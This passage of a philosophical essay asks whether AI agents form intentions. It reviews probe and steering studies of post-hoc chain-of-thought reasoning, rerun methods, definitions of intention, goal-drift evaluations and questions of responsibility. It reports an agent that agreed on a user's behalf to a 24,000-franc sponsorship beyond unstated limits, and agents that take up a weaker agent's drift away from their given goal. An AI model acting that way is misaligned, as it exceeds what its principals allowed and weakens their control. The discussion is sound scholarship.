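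In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) accept a similar point about their own probes. They looked up which words their steering vectors made more likely, and for questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, these included "impossible". They concluded that the probes had found general concepts from which one could infer the answer, rather than a dedicated signal for "my answer is A".

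### Easy questions and hard ones

Cox and colleagues tested five models trained to follow instructions but not specially to reason. Each question had two possible answers. On questions about anachronisms and socially acceptable behaviour, probes scored about 0.99 or higher before the reasoning began. On logic puzzles, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

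Reasoning helped most on the logic puzzles, where the answer was hardest to predict before the model reasoned. It raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65 to 90 per cent on these puzzles, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on anachronisms.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an abstract of the same work, reports that steering also changed over 50 per cent of the answers. That figure means little alone, because a model disturbed so much that it was guessing between two answers would change about half of them. The better evidence is that steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers than steering in random directions of equal strength. As with the tool calls, though, the steering continued through the reasoning and the final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted partly on the choice of the answer token itself.

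They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, which *is* trained to reason. Its probes were mostly weaker, and steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9. They suggest that such models rely more on the reasoning text to reach an answer.

The study by Boppana and colleagues shows that much larger reasoning models can commit early as well, if the question is easy enough. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning:

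- a probe reads the model's activity so far;
- the researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once;
- another language model reads the reasoning text and says whether it has reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. In a typical example, a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe immediately put over 90 per cent on one answer, but DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. This contrast between the two benchmarks was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS 120B. Smaller models also needed more reasoning than larger ones before their answers to the recall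 questions became predictable.

Even on the recall questions, the reasoning was sometimes genuine. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about what a line of code would print, the probe first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. After the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, the probe predicted a different answer. In general, responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and sudden realisations per step as the others.

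Forecasting shows a similar mixture. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model news articles and questions about future events. They ran it ten times on each question with its usual reasoning and ten times with the reasoning section left empty. The answer without reasoning matched the most common answer with reasoning for 67 per cent of questions in the main test set, and for 64 and 56 per cent in two other sets. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. The research came from Goodfire and Eternis, and Eternis makes the model.

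In the paper's data, the model starts with probabilities spread over several candidate answers, and on about two thirds of questions reasoning concentrates them on the leading one. The paper describes the forecast as largely fixed before the reasoning begins, but "leaning" seems a better word, especially since the most common answer after reasoning differed from the initial leading one on a third or more of the questions.

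### Settling partway through

On harder tasks, commitment tends to come during the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut three models' reasoning off after every sentence and made them answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. This sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, came on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning for Gemma 4, and after 43 to 68 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

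This doesn't contradict the evidence for earlier commitment, because Scalena and colleagues left out every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning. That removed many of the easy questions on which a model is most likely to have its answer from the start, and may have hidden some of the effect of difficulty.

They call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 5 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent when they altered numbers before it. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28 per cent of runs. In normal runs, the later reasoning agreed with the answer already reached, but mistakes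 in it could still change that answer.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of action. The researchers put GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid with walls, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers made it choose a move immediately.

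In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. By the last quarter this had risen to 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before stabilising, typically 49 per cent of the way through. Where the researchers could find an explicit announcement of the choice in the text, it came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had stabilised.

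Okcu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning for one move with reasoning from another, and the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Directly changing the model's internal activity during the reasoning gave only limited control over the choice. In this task, the decision seems to depend heavily on the written reasoning. Tool calls differ because a model can determine from the request whether any tool fits, but it has to work out a route around walls step by step.

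### Replaying a model's choice

In van Inwagen's replay argument, God returns the universe to the moment before Alice tells the truth or lies. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by keeping the text up to a certain point and regenerating the rest many times. Eric Bigelow and colleagues did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2025) to find single tokens after which the likely outcome changes. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues reran models from successive sentences of their reasoning to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer. Boppana and colleagues consider this a good way to study causes, but note that it can require too much computation for very large models or long chains of thought.

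Suppose 70 of 100 reruns from the start of the phone assistant's reasoning end in a tool call, and 97 of 100 do when the reruns start just after the sentence "The user probably wants the song from the film". The first figure has a sampling error of about 9 percentage points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The sentence made a tool call much more likely, and the choice was nearly settled after it.

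Reruns can also show *where* the chance did its work, which matters for the luck objection. Let $q$ be the probability of a tool call once a particular chain of thought is complete. Some of the variation between runs comes from the reasoning, which makes $q$ high in some and low in others, and the rest comes from the final draw:

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\overline{q(1-q)},$$

where a bar means an average over runs. Imagine that $q$ is 0.98 in 70 runs and 0.02 in the other 30. Then the total is 0.213, of which the reasoning contributes 0.193 and the final draw 0.020. About nine tenths of the variation arose while the model was reasoning.

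A model like this would resemble Dennett's and Mele's two-stage account of free choice, in which chance affects which considerations come up and the resulting judgement nearly fixes the decision. If $q$ were 0.7 in every run, all the chance would come at the end, as in the version of Alice's story that worries libertarians most. These numbers are invented, but the grid-world results look more like the two-stage account. At the last point Okcu and colleagues tested, the model always made the move that was most probable.

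Reruns are only partly like God's replays, because they restore the text and the model's weights but use new random numbers. If the researchers also restored the seed, and the chip did its sums in the same order, every rerun would be the same. The text and weights are therefore like List's undecided state of mind, which leaves out the details that determine the outcome. Different outcomes show that the text and weights leave the action open, but not whether the physical world does.

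Identical outcomes can mislead too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a model always takes the most probable token, a rerun from the middle of its reasoning has to reproduce the original ending. A hundred identical reruns at temperature 0 would therefore not show when the model committed. Likewise, if determinism is true of people, every replay from a century before Ruth's birth would end with her on the train, although she had not settled on taking it at that point.

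Rerunning the model can't answer the luck objection either. Van Inwagen's followers ask how a free choice differs from the output of a randomising device, and a language model contains such a device, the sampler. The network calculates probabilities, and the sampler draws from them to produce the outcome of a given run. Reruns can measure both contributions precisely, but they can't settle whether an outcome that depends on the sampler is under anyone's control.

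### Decodable, effective and settled

An action is *decodable* from a model's state if an observer can predict it from that state. The state is *causally effective* if changing it would change the action. The model is *settled* on the action if nearly every continuation from that state under normal sampling would end in the action, and modest reasons against it would not change the outcome. The last condition is limited to modest reasons because even Ruth would give up the train if her sister went abroad.

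Zhang and colleagues show how these can come apart. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, work through short sums and finish with a yes or a no, for example on whether a total was even. At each token, they calculated how much more probable the model made "yes" than "no":

$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}).$$

They counted the model as committed once $\delta$ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 and never again favoured the other. A $\delta$ of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 0.88, as in the phone assistant example at a temperature of 0.5. In their main tests, the model committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. A probe could recover $\delta$ from the model's activity. Steering could shift $\delta$, but it did not reliably change the answer the model wrote. In some runs, the model committed early to a wrong answer.

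Among the tasks that Cox and colleagues used, the questions about acceptable behaviour are the best candidates for cases where models settle on an answer before reasoning. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 2 per cent of them. Supplying reasoning with a mistake in it changed between 10 and 38 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. On questions about anachronisms, the probes did about as well and an ellipsis changed no more than 14 per cent of the answers, but mistaken reasoning changed between 52 and 78 per cent. A person whose mind was made up would not normally give way so easily to one bad argument, so although the models had an answer to the anachronism questions before reasoning, they were not firmly committed to it.

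For tool calls, there is evidence that models lean toward an action early and that this leaning is easy to decode. The leaning may also influence which action they take, but to show that, an experiment would have to stop steering the model before the reasoning starts. Nobody in these studies reran the models many times from just before the reasoning to see how often the same action followed, so we don't know whether they were settled by then. In the grid world, the model plainly was not settled at the start, but in most cases it seems to have been by about halfway. Whether being settled in this sense is enough for an intention depends on what else an intention has to do.

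## Do artificial agents have intentions?

On the least demanding view, a system has intentions if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance and the design stance. In principle, someone taking the physical stance could predict a chess program's next move from the currents in the computer's chips. Someone taking the design stance relies on what the programmers built the program to do, for example that clicking "undo" takes back a move. But the easiest way to predict the program's play is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. If you attack its queen, you can expect the program to move or defend it.

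For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. The chess program easily qualifies, and nobody has to find an intention inside it first. A thermostat barely qualifies, because attributing a desire for 20 degrees to it adds little to knowing how it works.

### Explanation as evidence

List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. On his view, a system can be an agent even if nobody interprets it as one, just as gravity, which explains how things move, would exist even if nobody had thought of it.

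List asks whether AI systems can have free will, and his first condition for it is intentional agency. The other two are alternative possibilities and causal control. Suppose a program built on a language model books Ruth's travel. It has intentional agency if some of its states represent the world, such as the timetable, and others represent its goals, such as getting her to her destination by noon. It has alternative possibilities if the best explanation of its behaviour involves a choice between the train and the coach. It has causal control if its goals and representations make the difference to what it books. For example, if someone changed its goal to spending as little as possible, it would book the coach, whereas a tiny rounding difference in a chip would not normally change the booking.

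List doesn't require the system to be random or unpredictable, because the alternatives he means are agential possibilities, which don't specify the exact physical state. He doesn't require consciousness either. He sees no contradiction in a system that chooses and controls its actions without experiencing anything, or in one that has experiences but controls nothing.

The chess program is a problem for this account. It considers every permitted move and selects the one that scores best, so it seems to meet all three conditions, yet few people would credit it with free will. List excludes it because it can be described just as well, and more simply, as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board, without mentioning choice. He attributes free will to a system only when treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives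 do.

List himself mentions a possible reply, that stating the rule may require the program's scoring function, in which case the choice remains. Another difficulty is that the answer may depend on who needs the explanation. List suggests that an AI system might qualify as having free will if its complexity made other explanations infeasible in practice. A chess program built on a large neural network might then have free will when an older program did not, although both only play chess. If engineers later found a simple account of the network, the evidence for its free will would disappear without any change in the program. List can say that the engineers would have discovered their mistake, but this brings back some of the dependence on interpreters that he wanted to avoid.

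Sven Nyholm objects that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, so he thinks we should see what they do as collaborations that humans start and supervise. List replies that a system can be an agent while it works on a task and inactive the rest of the time, like an animal that hibernates. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody specified in advance.

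List mainly sets out criteria and doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further and argues that some agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. These agents combine a model with memory and components for planning and acting. They set themselves goals, break them down into plans and adjust the plans in response to feedback. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Spitenik can show what the three conditions imply, but because it is fictional, only Voyager can be evidence that an existing system meets them. List would drop the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser kind of free will and he thinks there is only one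 kind.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List conflates functional autonomy with the free will that makes someone responsible. A system has functional autonomy if it can pursue a goal flexibly without a human directing each step. The free will that makes someone responsible requires more, including the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. This objection is not quite fair to List, who explicitly separates free will from moral responsibility and says that the first is not enough for the second. It is stronger as a criticism of his terminology. Many people care about free will because they care about responsibility, so they may take "this system has free will" to mean more than List does.

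### Intending an outcome or merely foreseeing it

Even if a system is an agent, we still have to work out which outcomes it intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that engineers can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends the outcomes that are its reasons for acting. The test for whether an outcome is one of these reasons is whether the agent would still have reason to act as it did if the outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would stop if they were certain to grow without water, so she intends their growth.

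Let $U(a)$ be the value that an agent expects from its act $a$. Let $U_Y(a')$ be the value it would expect from some other act $a'$ if all the outcomes in a set $Y$ were guaranteed. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$U(a)\le U_Y(a')$$

and no smaller set taken from $Y$ would satisfy this.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage is worth £5,000 to Bob. If he doesn't care about the car, the fire is worth £15,000 to him. If he dislikes Alice and values destroying her car at £6,000, the fire is worth £21,000. The table gives the value to Bob of *not* lighting the fire.

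| What happens without a fire | Bob doesn't care about the car | Bob wants the car destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £0 |
| He gets the insurance money | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| The car is destroyed | £0 | £6,000 |
| Both | £20,000 | £26,000 |

In the first column, a guarantee of the insurance money is enough to make him leave the garage standing, because £20,000 is more than £15,000. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed makes no difference. He therefore intends to get the money and merely foresees the loss of the car. In the second column, only both guarantees together would stop him, since £20,000 and £6,000 are each less than £21,000. He therefore intends both outcomes. If destroying the car were worth only £500 to him, he would welcome it without intending it, because he wouldn't sacrifice a £5,000 garage for it.

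Under this definition, what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In Chisholm's example, a nephew on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who is in fact the uncle. The nephew doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't believe the pedestrian is his uncle. Ward and colleagues also exclude outcomes that an agent gets by luck. Suppose a video app recommends addictive clips to keep a man watching, and some nights he falls asleep with the app running, which counts as viewing time. The app intends him to watch on the nights he stays awake, but not on the nights he falls asleep, because then the clips would have played to the end whatever it had recommended.

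Lawyers sometimes want a broader notion of intention. If someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it, the law may treat the passengers' deaths as intended because they were almost certain to happen, even if the bomber did not want them. Ward and colleagues' definition does not count such deaths as intended.

### Testing for intentions from outside

Researchers usually can't read off what a machine believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it learned to run to the right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so on this test it had not intended to get the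 coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed to be after the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended him to get help.

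In another exchange, a user asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he claimed to know how. But the model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence, which was supposed only to guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, changed something else as well. Language models' replies also vary from run to run, so a convincing test would need many replies to each version of the question.

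The behavioural test is also very broad. Ward and colleagues accept that any system that adapts when its surroundings change may count as having intentions. A thermostat stops heating if something else keeps the room warm, so on this test it intends to warm the room. They think attributing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better we can model it as rationally pursuing a goal.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how strongly a machine's behaviour suggests an intention. They model its situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Let $P$ be the probability that the machine's way of acting leads to a certain event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Let $P_{\max}$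 and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable way of acting would give. Then the intention quotient $\rho$ and the scope of agency $\sigma$ are

$$\rho=\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}},\qquad \sigma=P_{\max}-P_{\min}.$$

Suppose the most careful driving would leave a 10 per cent chance of a collision, the most dangerous driving would make it 60 per cent, and the car's actual driving makes it 50 per cent. Then $\rho=0.4/0.5=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The car is driving almost as it would if its goal were to hit the pedestrian, and it could have made a collision much less likely.

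In a case study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on an icy road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to cause or avoid the collision. The researchers therefore varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 versions, the quotient averaged 0.86 and the scope of agency 0.52, both above the thresholds they had set for evidence of intention. A second car scored 0.53 after 100 versions, which was inconclusive, and a third scored 0.14.

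A car can have a high quotient without trying to hit anyone. A car whose only goal is to arrive quickly, and which never brakes for people, might well score close to 1, but it would drive the same way if there were no pedestrian to hit. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the collision would be a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot access an agent's beliefs and gives only incomplete evidence. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the two measures as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

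After a real incident, investigators may have no such model, in which case they have to work from records of what the agent did. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's computers. If its log shows that it searched for one file and stopped as soon as it found it, this is evidence that it broke in to get that file.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recommends that courts rely on logs of an agent's interactions. He thinks these logs are better evidence than the internal states of a neural network, which nobody can yet interpret reliably enough for a trial.

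### Can current agents keep to a plan?

These definitions concern the intention *with which* an agent acts. An agent can have a distal intention, such as Ruth's intention on Tuesday to take Friday's train, only if it keeps its goals over time, works out how to achieve them, and drops a plan when there is good reason to.

Some language agents start with a rough plan and fill in the means later, much as Bratman describes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, reflections and plans as text. The inhabitant begins the day with a rough outline, then breaks it down into hours and minutes. In one test, an inhabitant planned a Valentine's Day party, and invitations reached twelve others. Five came and three had other commitments.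 The remaining four had expressed interest but never planned to go, which resembles the difference between wanting to do something and intending to do it.

Other agents choose means that nobody wanted. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to the end he had given it, but it conflicted with limits he hadn't thought to state. A human assistant who did this would have had a plan, though a bad one, so the case is clearer evidence of poor judgement than of a lack of intention.

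Researchers have studied persistence by trying to pull agents away from their goals. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, over texts of more than 100,000 tokens. They also had agents pursue a second goal as a means to something else, to see whether they would keep pursuing it for its own sake. Every agent tended to drift further from its original goal when a long task required it to adapt and its surroundings pushed it away from that goal, though some kept to it much better than others.

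*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In a simulated stock market, they kept maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund even when researchers pressed them to do otherwise. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept drifting instead of returning to the goal they had been given. How well a model ranked conflicting instructions did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift.

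A person who took over a colleague's half-finished work would normally notice that it had gone off course and ask what the job was. The agents' failure suggests that their goal depends heavily on the text in front of them, including the supposed record of the work so far. The failure doesn't mean that they have no goal. Ruth might also misjudge her plans if someone replaced a week of entries in her diary, but she could compare the entries with her memories.

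A planner needs more than persistence, since even an agent that never reconsidered anything would show no drift. There is some small-scale evidence that language models can also drop part of a plan for a good reason. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and told it that he would do so only after saying "monkey". The model first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, turned to "banana". It dropped a means that had served its purpose and kept the end. It is much less clear whether agents can tell a good reason from mere pressure during a task that lasts for days.

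Yao denies that current systems hold normative commitments. In his view, they create a "functional illusion" of shared planning by breaking down the user's goal, adjusting to replies and keeping track of the conversation. This objection is serious if having intentions requires an agent to recognise inconsistency as a mistake. A model may apologise when someone points out that its plan is inconsistent, but the apology is weak evidence that it recognises the mistake unless the plan also changes and stays changed. If any state that guides action, rules out options and persists counts as an intention, some artificial agents already have intentions, though often fragile ones.

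### Inconsistent answers and role-play

One reason to doubt that language models have intentions is that a model may give different answers when different people ask it the same question, or when one person rephrases it. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they piece together likely text without reference to its meaning. If a model has no stable views, it seems wrong to say it has beliefs, and without beliefs it can hardly have intentions.

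Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that training a model to predict text could still give it beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction, just as a map helps someone describe the way from Prague to Toronto. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models internally represent the locations of places and the dates of events, and that these representations hold up when the wording changes. This supports the claim that models have something like beliefs about geography and history. It doesn't show that they have equally stable goals. The experiments on drift are better evidence about the stability of goals.

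Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of chatbots as playing characters. He and his colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If you make it reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. It had not settled on any object, although the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind. The way agents continue a weaker agent's drift is also consistent with this view, since a system that plays whatever character the text suggests would continue the drift.

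But role-play doesn't always exclude intention. An actor who plays a poisoner would be horrified if the glass contained real poison, so he doesn't intend to poison anyone. An agent that plays a helpful assistant, however, makes real payments when it has access to a bank account. If it looks for another way to pay when the first fails, and stops when the bill is settled, its behaviour is aimed at a result outside the role-play. The twenty questions example also doesn't apply to every system. If a model writes down the object in its private notes before the game and consults them when it answers, the notes hold it to one object.

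### Does agency need experience or life?

Other sceptics think no improvement in planning could be enough. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that an agent's beliefs and desires have definite content only if it has conscious experience. Suppose a delivery robot has a state that guides it to room 12, which is the only room with a blue door. Its behaviour may not show whether the state is about room 12 or the room with the blue door. MacBride thinks no facts an outside observer could discover would fully settle such questions. An agent whose beliefs and desires had no definite content couldn't work out which action they favoured, so it would be stuck in what he calls choice paralysis.

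Yet the robot delivers the letter. MacBride can reply that this is mere movement, not choice, but then the paralysis is not visible in the robot's behaviour. Further tests can also narrow down the content. If someone repaints the door and the robot still goes to room 12, the colour did not guide it. Some uncertainty might always remain, but it is not obvious how having an experience would remove it.

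A related view is that only living things can be agents. Keith Farnsworth argued in 2017 that the main obstacle to free will in present robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", roughly things whose parts produce and maintain one another, as an organism's do. An animal must find food or die, so its goals matter to it in a way that a delivery schedule doesn't matter to a robot. This plausibly explains where goals first came from. It gives less reason to think that a goal must have this origin to guide planning, since people intend many things unrelated to survival, and some intend things that will kill them.

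### Moral status and responsibility without consciousness

If an agent could have intentions without experiencing anything, would it matter what happened to it? *AI Wellbeing* treats language agents that plan as the strongest case that existing AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The argument is easiest to follow on theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants. On such a theory, if the inhabitant of Smallville wants guests at her party, it is good for her when they come, whether or not she feels pleased.

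Peter Singer, by contrast, holds that a being that can't suffer or enjoy things has no interests at all. Defenders of the desire theory can point out that people seem to be harmed by things they never experience, such as a betrayal they don't discover. But these people are conscious, so the examples don't show that something that has never felt anything could be harmed. For a system like that, agency alone seems a weak basis for moral status.

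List thinks that responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack, and that AI systems may eventually become candidates for responsibility. He compares them with companies, which many people hold responsible even though companies have no experiences of their own. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) also challenges the view that moral responsibility requires consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach* argues instead that an agent can revise its ultimate goals in light of values only if things matter to it in experience, and that responsibility requires emotions such as guilt and regret.

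The answer may depend on the kind of responsibility. If being responsible means deserving to suffer for what one has done, as in Pereboom's notion of basic desert, an agent that can't suffer can't get what it deserves. If the point of holding an agent responsible is to change how it behaves, the agent may only need to understand criticism and act on it.

*The Pragmatist Approach* also warns that developers might escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision. But attributing an intention to a machine needn't excuse anyone, just as a company's responsibility for a fraud doesn't excuse the managers who arranged it. Yao notes that a Californian law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability merely by arguing that it acted autonomously.
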